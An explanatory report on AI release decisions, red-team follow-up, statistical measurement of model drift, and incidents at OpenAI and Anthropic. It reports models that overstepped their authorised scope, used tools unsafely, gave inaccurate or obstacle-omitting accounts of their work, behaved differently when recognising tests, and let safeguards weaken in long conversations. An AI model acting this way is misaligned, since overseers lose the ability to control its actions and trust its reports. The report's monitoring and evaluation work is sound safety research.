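OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates. Its largest promise was to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, based on qualitative signals if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

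### A release that tests did stop

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope or on how it told users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

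Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. One improvement was that it gave up less readily on difficult tasks. This left OpenAI with a trade-off, because the persistence that makes a model useful on a long job can also make it continue when it should stop and ask.

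Customers would probably have liked persistence, just as they had liked the flattering GPT-4o in April 2025. This time OpenAI had tests for the less attractive side of the behaviour and an earlier result to compare with. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not identify those evaluations. A tester with two worse scores can leave the release manager to explain them, instead of having to win an argument that the model feels off.

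The circumstances also made it easier for OpenAI to cancel the release. The company had spent the summer explaining how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it had just paused work with tools on its most capable models after a separate training incident. Releasing a model that exceeded its authority would have been embarrassing that week. But OpenAI announced the cancellation a day before its developer conference, which was an awkward time to do it. Most public information comes from one executive's interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, and no outsider has confirmed that safety was the only reason.

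OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The release tests whether OpenAI had fixed the faults or merely waited. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's summary of the safety results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra and a sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

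Poor reporting was one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1, so part of the problem seems to have survived into the version OpenAI released. How much is unclear, because OpenAI's summary compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1, and GPT-6.2 could still be a large improvement on the shelved version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, has a section headed "Blocker Deception", which suggests that the company now tests for this habit specifically.

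OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean things have got worse, since the evaluations grow more misleading with each model. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because awareness of a test doesn't always change behaviour, but the concern is a good reason to retest faults in conditions that look like ordinary work.

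### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its sycophancy fixes and had not arranged independent verification. OpenAI gave better evidence on August 7 in the GPT-5 system card, which reported sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a fall of 64 percent. These are the company's own measurements, but they show that OpenAI had the missing evaluation within about four months.

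It is harder to tell whether sycophancy still gets the same attention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment, with sections on deceptive interactions and simulated users in mental distress. Sycophancy does not appear in any of their headings. OpenAI may well measure it under another heading, or without publishing the result.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that behaviour can now block a launch. Deception and reliability, both on the list OpenAI drew up in 2025, figured in the decision. But GPT-6.1 had bad scores, whereas in April 2025 the scores were good and only the testers were worried. OpenAI promised to block a launch in that situation too, but it has not publicly described a case in which it did.

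OpenAI took longer to build a formal process for handling findings. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared in September 2026, more than sixteen months after the post-mortem. It sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models act against their developers' intentions, and it came with six reports from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. Publishing findings lets outsiders ask later what became of them, which nobody could do with the testers' comments on GPT-4o.

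### Research on red teaming without follow-up

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared the industry's red-team exercises with the research literature and found little agreement on what such an exercise was for, who should carry it out, or what should follow from its results. It concluded that red teaming could be valuable, but that presenting it as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater". Published testing has become far more detailed in the two years since, but the criticism about what should follow from the results is less outdated than the rest.

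A single round of fixes rarely settles a red-team finding. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but when the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time. The original evaluations had mainly used existing attacks, much as a developer might retest Lark with the same odd phrasing. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on the work of Microsoft's red team, recommends repeated cycles of attack and repair.

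Outside testers may also have nowhere to send a finding. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a shared system for passing a report to every developer whose models have the same flaw. These proposals borrow from software security, where outside researchers can press a company to fix a flaw by setting a date for publishing it. Google's Project Zero, for instance, normally publishes a flaw after 90 days even if the software's maker has not fixed it. Such a deadline would be riskier for a method of getting weapons advice from a chatbot, because publication could help attackers long before anyone had a reliable fix.

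Barkett and colleagues' point about findings that can't change the outcome fits the GPT-4o case well. But none of these works measures how many findings developers fix before release, or how many return. Developers have those figures but don't publish them, so outsiders can't tell whether Lark's 20 percent would be typical or unusually bad.

### Which findings should block a release?

A determined tester can always find something wrong with a general-purpose model, so a developer that held back a release for every finding would never release anything. Delay can also make the public less safe. If a new version of Lark fixes eight known faults and introduces two minor ones, customers keep using the version with the eight faults until the developer releases the new one. A rule that every finding stops a release may even distort the findings, because testers hesitate to file a report that will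 stop a launch and managers learn to call serious faults minor.

A workable rule is that only high or critical findings should block a release, until a retest shows that a fix or a safeguard around the model works. A finding without a severity rating should count as high until somebody rates it, and so should any safety test on which the new model does worse than the old one. The release can go ahead with other findings unresolved if each has an owner, a deadline and a signed risk acceptance.

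Applied to the log, this rule would have stopped Lark on day 30 because the intrusion phrasing had failed its retest, nobody had yet retested the false claims about checks, and nobody had rated the medication finding. The rudeness in long conversations would not have stopped it.

The rule mentions safeguards because some findings have no fix. When OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's top threshold for cyber capability, it could not simply remove the knowledge from the model. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against cyber abuse before release, and it limited the full capabilities to a small group of approved users. These measures satisfy the rule only if someone has attacked the protections and found that they hold.

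Under the rule, the GPT-4o testers' unease would have counted as an unrated finding, and the launch would have waited until someone rated it. To do that, a team might have written fifty prompts in which a user describes a plainly bad plan, then counted how often the old and new versions approved. This could be done in a day or two. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, so holding each one for three days would have delayed releases by about fifteen days in total.

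A release manager can get around the rule by rating a high finding as medium, so it matters a lot who sets the rating. Lark's developer could leave the rating to the red team and let the release manager lower it only in writing, with the tester's objection attached. The tester may sometimes be wrong and delay the launch unnecessarily, but the written record would at least let the developer count how often that happens and adjust the rating scale.

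## What is model drift, and how is it measured?

A red-team finding describes one version of a model on the day of the test. After release, the developer keeps adjusting the model, and its users and the world it answers questions about also change. Any of these changes can cause model drift, and a measure that detects one kind of drift may miss the others.

### Three kinds of drift

Data drift is a change in *P*(*x*), the mix of requests (*x*) that a system receives. Suppose that in January, 70 percent of Lark's conversations are about programming, 20 percent about writing and 10 percent about health, and that by June the shares are 55, 25 and 20 percent. If 0.2 percent of its programming replies, 0.5 percent of its writing replies and 5 percent of its health replies are unsafe, its overall rate of unsafe replies rises from about 0.7 to 1.2 percent, even though it answers each question exactly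 as it did before.

Concept drift is a change in *P*(*y* | *x*), the correct answer to a given question. Suppose a customer asks Lark which version of a software library is safe to install. The correct answer is version 4.2 until a researcher publishes a serious flaw in it. If Lark still recommends 4.2 after that, its advice is dangerous.

Behavioural drift is a change in how a system responds to the same request, *x*. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so drift has to be defined using probabilities. If *Q*ₜ(*a* | *x*) is the probability that Lark gives reply *a* to request *x* at time *t*, Lark's behaviour has drifted when *Q*ₜ differs between two dates. For example, Lark might refuse a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi 98 times out of 100 in March, but only 80 times out of 100 in June.

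Restoring an older version of Lark helps only with behavioural drift. The older version would recommend the same flawed library and be just as bad at health advice.

### Why a chatbot changes when its name does not

Retraining is the obvious cause of behavioural drift, and it can affect behaviour unrelated to what the developer meant to change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which training on insecure code made a model hostile on unrelated subjects, and training on harmless data weakened a model's refusals.

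A developer can also change a chatbot without retraining it. A new line in the system prompt affects every conversation at once, and bad ones caused trouble for Grok on X three times in 2025. Memory lets something a user said last month influence today's reply. A new tool such as web search makes replies depend on pages that other people write. Replies can also change with the serving software, which runs the model on the provider's computers and may store its weights less precisely to save money. The same message can also get a different reply late in a long conversation, as Bing's users discovered in 2023.

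A user experiences one chatbot, so it makes more sense to let *x* be only the user's latest message and treat everything else as part of the system. That includes the system prompt, the memory and the earlier conversation, even though they are technically part of the model's input.

Kaplan found that letting a model reason before it answers can hide drift almost entirely. He trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that was subtly harmful. He then tested it on questions unrelated to medicine, such as whether it would take more access or resources than a task needed. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful and the model reasoned before answering, it gave the safe answer only 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same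 model gave the safe answer 30 points less often.

Kaplan induced this drift deliberately, and only one of his two models could reason, so nobody knows whether large commercial models would behave the same way. But operators shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a developer that tests only the default setting could miss a change that some of its customers will see.

### The prime-number test

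In 2023 many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse. *ChatLog* (2023) had begun recording ChatGPT's answers to fixed questions daily and monthly. In the study that drew most of the attention, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent. GPT-4's average reply also shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June version skipped the reasoning and answered "no".

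Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent. They repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version actually checked for divisors, even when it wrote out the steps. The test showed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but gave no evidence that it had lost an ability.

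Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in a revised version of the paper that October. On the expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, which is close to chance. The objection still explains most of the original drop, though perhaps not all of it. If the March version again got 97.6 percent of the primes right, it must also have got about 70 percent of the composites right, which it couldn't have done by always guessing "prime". The new composites may have been easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which excluded numbers with small factors.

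The code test had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this kind of change can still break a customer's product. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that an update could make a model worse at some tasks, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

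Some of the drift was for the better. GPT-4 directly answered 21 percent of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5 percent in June. The share fell from 78 to 31 percent when the questions came with a well-known jailbreak. But these figures, too, measure behaviour rather than ability, and a model that has stopped giving dangerous answers to one set of prompts may still be able to give them to another.

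### Measuring a change in what users ask

Banks use the population stability index to check whether their current loan applicants resemble the people on whom they built their credit model. The same index can measure a shift in the topics of Lark's conversations. If *p*ⱼ is the share of topic *j* in the baseline period, *q*ⱼ its share now and *k* the number of topics, the index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (q_j - p_j)\,\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

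For Lark's change from 70, 20 and 10 percent to 55, 25 and 20 percent, the three terms are

$$(-0.15)\ln\frac{0.55}{0.70} + 0.05\,\ln\frac{0.25}{0.20} + 0.10\,\ln\frac{0.20}{0.10}$$

or 0.0362 + 0.0112 + 0.0693, which makes about 0.117. Health contributes more than half of this because its share doubled, although programming's share moved by more percentage points.

By the usual rule of thumb, a population stability index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate shift, and anything higher a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) traces these cut-offs to the textbook author Lewis. Others use different cut-offs. For example, *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, calls anything above 0.2 significant. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objects that people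 use such cut-offs without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real shifts.

Whether an index value is evidence of drift depends on the sample size. If nothing has changed and each period has *n* conversations across *k* topics, the index is distributed roughly as 2/*n* times a chi-square variable with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. With three topics and 50 conversations per period, chance produces a value above 0.117 about 23 percent of the time. With 5,000 per period, chance produces a value above 0.0024 only 5 percent of the time, so 0.117 would be overwhelming evidence of a shift.

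The index also becomes infinite if a topic appears in one period and not in the other, so analysts usually group rare topics together. It can't detect a change within a topic either. Health could stay at 10 percent of conversations while users shift from asking about headaches to asking about stopping medication.

### Measuring a change in what the model answers

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of replies could have come from the same unchanged system. You send the same prompts on two dates and calculate a number *S* for how different the replies are. Then you mix all the replies together, deal them at random into two new groups of the original sizes, and calculate the difference again. After repeating this *B* times, you count how often a random deal gave a difference at least as large as the real one:

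$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\{S^{(b)} \ge S\}$$

where *S*⁽ᵇ⁾ is the difference in the *b*th deal, and the bold **1** counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. If the result is below 0.05, say, you reject the idea that nothing has changed.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a very cheap way to do this. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible token before it chooses one. Some providers will return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and averaged each token's log probability over repeated requests. If *ā*ᵢ⁽¹⁾ and *ā*ᵢ⁽²⁾ are the averages for token *i* on the two dates and *m* is the number of tokens, then

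$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

In laboratory tests, this method could detect as little as one step of additional training. Checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year. An earlier project that ran full benchmarks four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with openly published weights, whose users might expect stability. They found none at the 19 endpoints OpenAI ran. No provider confirmed a change. Two said they couldn't share details, and two others did not reply. The count is therefore an estimate, although the researchers counted only shifts far outside an endpoint's normal variation.

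The method works only where providers return log probabilities, which 23 percent of the endpoints checked did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this limit by looking for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two answers. A small change to the model can then shift it toward one answer, which can be seen in the replies without log probabilities.

Neither method shows whether a change made the model more dangerous. A harmless software upgrade could trigger an alert, so a developer would have to follow up with questions about safety.

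### How many prompts does it take?

Safety tests need far more prompts, because unsafe replies are rare. Suppose Lark's developer wants to know whether an update has raised the rate of unsafe replies from 1 to 2 percent. With rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of prompts needed for each version is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real rise at 80 percent. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts per version. With only 200 prompts, the developer would expect two unsafe replies from the old version and four from the new one, a gap that chance often produces. Detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent would take about 23,500 prompts per version.

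These figures assume that each prompt is independent evidence. Six paraphrases of one question provide less evidence than six different questions, so Kaplan counts each underlying question once. He also had every version of his models answer every question twice, so any difference between a version's two sets of answers must be noise. On the self-interest questions, 2 of the 40 comparisons falsely indicated a real difference, as expected with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. A developer could run the same check on Lark before trusting any comparison between versions.

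### Catching a slow rise

If a developer repeats a 5 percent test every hour, it will get about 438 false alarms a year even when nothing changes. If it sets the bar high enough to avoid them, it can miss a small rise that lasts for weeks. The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, handles this by adding up small excesses over time:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + u_t - \mu_0 - k)$$

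Here *u*ₜ is today's count of unsafe replies, *µ*₀ the normal count and *k* an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum *C*ₜ starts at zero and never goes below it, so a run of good days cannot hide a later problem. The alarm sounds when *C*ₜ exceeds a limit *h*.

Suppose Lark answers 500 test prompts a day and normally gives five unsafe replies. The developer wants to detect a doubling to ten, so it sets *k* at 2.5, half of the difference, and *h* at 10. Over five days the counts are 9, 10, 8, 11 and 10. The sum rises to 1.5, 4.0, 4.5, 8.0 and 10.5, which triggers the alarm on the fifth day. A chart that checks each day separately would usually trigger an alarm only at three standard deviations above normal, which here means a count of 12, so it would have missed the increase on all five days. A lower *h* gives an earlier warning but more false alarms.

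*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a newer method, which monitors a model continuously with a fixed set of prompts and measures the evidence of change with e-values. An e-value works like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the model has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair or worse, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. A developer can therefore check the e-value as often as it likes and report a change when the value reaches 20, without the extra false alarms that come from repeating an ordinary test.

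### A monitoring plan for Lark

Developers have little official guidance on how to combine these measures. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists what practitioners said was missing, including trusted methods, baselines for comparison, and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, but it sets no standard. One participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous, and another said it was often unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly.

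A plan for Lark that answers these complaints might look like this:

| Check | When | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 hidden prompts, given to the old and new versions | Before any change to weights, system prompt, memory, tools or serving software | Statistically significant rise in unsafe replies | Release manager holds the change |
| 500 prompts drawn at random from a larger hidden pool | Daily | Cumulative sum above 10 | Engineer on call restores the last good version |
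| 5,000 real conversations, with names removed | Weekly | Stability index above 0.1, or a rise in unsafe replies on any topic | Head of monitoring adds tests for that topic |
| 100 simulated conversations of 50 turns, in the public app | Before any change, and monthly | More unsafe late replies than in the previous version | Release manager holds the change or limits conversation length |
| User complaints, sorted by topic | Daily | Twice the usual number on any topic | Head of support files a finding with an owner |
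| Experts' review of the correct answers to the hidden prompts | Quarterly, and after events such as a drug recall | Any answer that is out of date | Subject expert corrects it and has Lark retested |

The thresholds need an exception for severe cases, because a single reply with working instructions for a weapon should prompt a response whatever the overall rate is.

The hidden prompts stay the same while Lark's users change, so they separate behavioural drift from data drift. They can't detect concept drift unless somebody updates the answers, so the plan includes experts. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that correct answers for live traffic are often late, expensive or unavailable, so updating the answers may be the hardest part of the plan to keep up.

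Long conversations need their own tests, run in the product people use. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and human graders scored each reply. Half of the conversations were on the ChatGPT website and half were through the API, the programming interface that nearly all automated tests use. GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was almost twice as intense through the API as on the website, and it referred users to outside help 40 times more often on the website. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, which behaved worse on the website.

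When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test two months later under the same API name, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. This shows that a safety result can go out of date within weeks. It is not evidence that OpenAI broke a promise of stability, because the company can update the model behind an API name without changing the name. Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and the human graders agreed only moderately, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

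For an AI agent, a long job is the equivalent of a long conversation. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, and faster drift later on. These figures come from a simulation of 847 workflows and depend on its assumptions, so Lark's developer can't use them to predict when a real agent will go wrong. The evidence that chat tests can't replace agent tests is stronger. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training made a misaligned model look safe in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

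User complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update. They are a poor measure of how common a fault is because, as a participant in NIST's workshops noted, most people ignore feedback forms and unhappy users are more likely to answer them. Users also won't complain about harmful replies they enjoy.

### How monitoring can mislead

Hidden prompts tend to leak. If they end up in Lark's training data, Lark can learn the expected replies and pass while its behaviour elsewhere gets worse. Narayanan and Kapoor listed this contamination among the hard problems of evaluation in an October 2023 talk, along with results that depend on a prompt's exact wording. The developer can replace a tenth of the prompts every month and compare Lark's results on old and new ones. If Lark does much better on the old prompts, they have probably leaked. When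 the tester is an outsider, the provider could also recognise the test prompts and send consistent answers only to them. Chauvin and colleagues think this would probably create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would hurt the provider's reputation more than the update it was hiding.

People can't read thousands of replies a day, so another language model usually grades them, and that model can drift too. If the grader starts to mark one safe reply in a hundred as unsafe, Lark's rate will appear to double from 1 to 2 percent. Kaplan argues that a grader's errors largely cancel out if the same grader judges both versions. The developer should therefore check that the grader hasn't changed by having it regrade, at every test, an archive of old replies that people have already graded. Because the replies are the same, any change in the marks comes from the grader. Even a stable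 grader will miss a change in Lark that involves only problems the grader can't detect.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, as OpenAI's newer models increasingly can. Kaplan had two other models rate how much each of his questions looked like a test. Drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests, but he could not rule out an effect. Lark's developer could take test prompts from real conversations, which would be harder to recognise as tests, and compare the results with those from its written prompts.

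Using real conversations creates a privacy problem, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. Removing names may not be enough. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could identify the person using it. Removing more detail protects users but makes it harder to see why a reply was dangerous. The developer could use a program to sort and grade the sample, let staff read only the conversations it flags, and delete all the conversations after 30 days. Staff would then never see unsafe replies the program missed unless they also read a small random sample of the rest.

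## What has gone wrong when nobody was watching for drift?

Few organisations have published enough about a change in a deployed AI system to show what happened and who noticed. The clearest accounts concern OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and a hospital alarm for sepsis. Anthropic has published two accounts, and in both, users noticed the change before the company's tests detected it.

### ChatGPT in long conversations

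Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26. The same day, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline number when a user first mentioned suicide, but break its own rules many messages later. OpenAI also admitted that its classifier, the program that decides which content to block, sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

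OpenAI's admission is good evidence that the weakness exists, because it went against the company's interest. OpenAI did not say when it discovered the weakness. It had a reason to look early, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's model, had behaved erratically in long sessions in February 2023.

A long conversation is riskier than a short one even if the safeguards don't weaken. If each reply has a 0.1 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 26 percent over 300 replies and 48 percent over 650. If the safeguards also weaken, the chance per reply rises as the conversation goes on. To detect the weakening, a tester has to compare late replies with early ones, because a total for the whole conversation doesn't separate the effect of weakening from the effect of length.

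*First Amended Complaint*, by Raine and Raine, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message in real time and flagged 377 for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but the system never stopped a conversation. Hours before his death, their son uploaded a photograph of his preparations, which the system scored at 0 percent.

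If these figures are right, the classifier failed on the most important image, but the weekly count still showed the danger. A chart of each account's flags, like the cumulative sum in Lark's monitoring plan, would have triggered an alarm well before the count reached 20.

Somebody would then have had to act on the alarm. In its August statement, OpenAI described a small team that reviews users who may harm others, but no equivalent for users who may harm themselves. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users that April. If one in 10,000 triggered such an alarm each week, OpenAI would have 50,000 accounts to review. A reviewer who read 50 a day could cover 250 in a working week, so the company would need 200 reviewers, which it could probably afford. Privacy is a stronger objection than cost, and OpenAI gave it as the reason for not reporting self-harm to the police. But a program could move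 such users to a stricter version of the chatbot without anyone reading their messages.

The family also criticises how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model their son used. Citing the GPT-5 system card, they allege that GPT-4o scored 100 percent on requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested single prompts, and 73.5 percent when it later tested multi-turn conversations. The second test's prompts may also have been harder, so conversation length may explain only part of the gap. Even so, a developer with only the first score would have seen no reason to investigate further.

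Conversation length may not be the only cause. Raine and Raine allege that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's instructions in May 2024, replacing a refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to keep the conversation going. They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of prohibited content and told the model to take extra care instead. Their son's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing fits the February change, but he may also have written more because his condition was getting worse.

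OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the suit, it argued that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes a passage in which OpenAI also blames his "misuse" of the product. The 100 referrals don't rebut the claim that safeguards weaken in long conversations, because the chatbot could have given most of them early, so their dates would be more informative than their number. His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what caused his death, but not to whether OpenAI was checking its safeguards.

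In November 2025, *The New York Times* reported that it had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. This count can't show how many would have had a crisis without ChatGPT.

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the Raines' suit with eleven others on February 3, over the opposition of Adam's father, and paused all twelve until a trial judge was appointed. The order decided only how to manage the cases, so it doesn't support either side's account. By December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) in The San Francisco Focal, a small local outlet.

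OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its consumer app on February 13, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. It had already reported progress on the underlying weakness in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), where it claimed to have cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also claimed more than 95 percent reliability in longer, harder conversations. OpenAI later began giving the model short summaries of earlier safety-related context, and measured a 39 percent improvement in suicide and self-harm cases. It has also announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, which this case called for. OpenAI reported all of these results itself.

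### Three faults in Claude

In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults in Anthropic's computing systems made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them in unusual detail.

The first fault began on August 5, when 0.8 percent of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model started going to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the problem far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server during this period. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably be sent there again, so some users had repeated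 problems while others noticed none.

The second fault, which began on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones. Nobody knew that a patch from December 2024 had been hiding this fault. Engineers removed the patch in late August because they believed they had fixed the problem it was written for.

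Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late August. It deployed a fix for the first fault on September 4, after 30 days, and finished rolling it out to all platforms two weeks later.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also admits it relied too heavily on noisy tests. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and it had no clear way to connect complaints to particular system changes.

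An average can hide a fault like the first one. Suppose Claude normally completes 80 percent of test tasks but only 40 percent on the wrong servers. With 0.8 percent of requests affected, the overall rate falls by about a third of a percentage point. By the sample-size formula used for Lark, a developer would need roughly 246,000 prompts before the change and as many again after it to detect that drop reliably. If it tested each group of servers separately, about 20 prompts per group would be enough. Neither approach would find the fault if the developer sent the prompts to a test system unaffected by the misrouting.

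Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment.

### Claude Code gets forgetful

Half a year later, users were again the first to notice a change, this time in the behaviour of an agent that could work through long programming jobs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints of March and April 2026 to three updates.

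On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses could make the program look frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much faster replies. After complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 and called it the wrong trade-off. Users could have switched back, but most kept the default and got less reasoning because of a deliberate decision. The model was the same, which fits Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models.

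The second update, on March 26, introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps its earlier reasoning as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away, but the program then cleared it on every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost that record, so it repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

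The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated changes made it hard to reproduce inside the company. When Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 the faulty code to review, with the surrounding code for context, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

The third update, on April 16, added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool uses and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Broader tests then showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

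The September 2025 remedies evidently didn't prevent this. They mainly targeted the servers that run the model, whereas the new faults were in the product built around it. Customers who used Claude directly through the API were unaffected. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public version, test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and release risky changes gradually. Some customers remained unconvinced, and Fortune (2026) reports that several had cancelled their subscriptions.

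### Why faults of quality matter for safety

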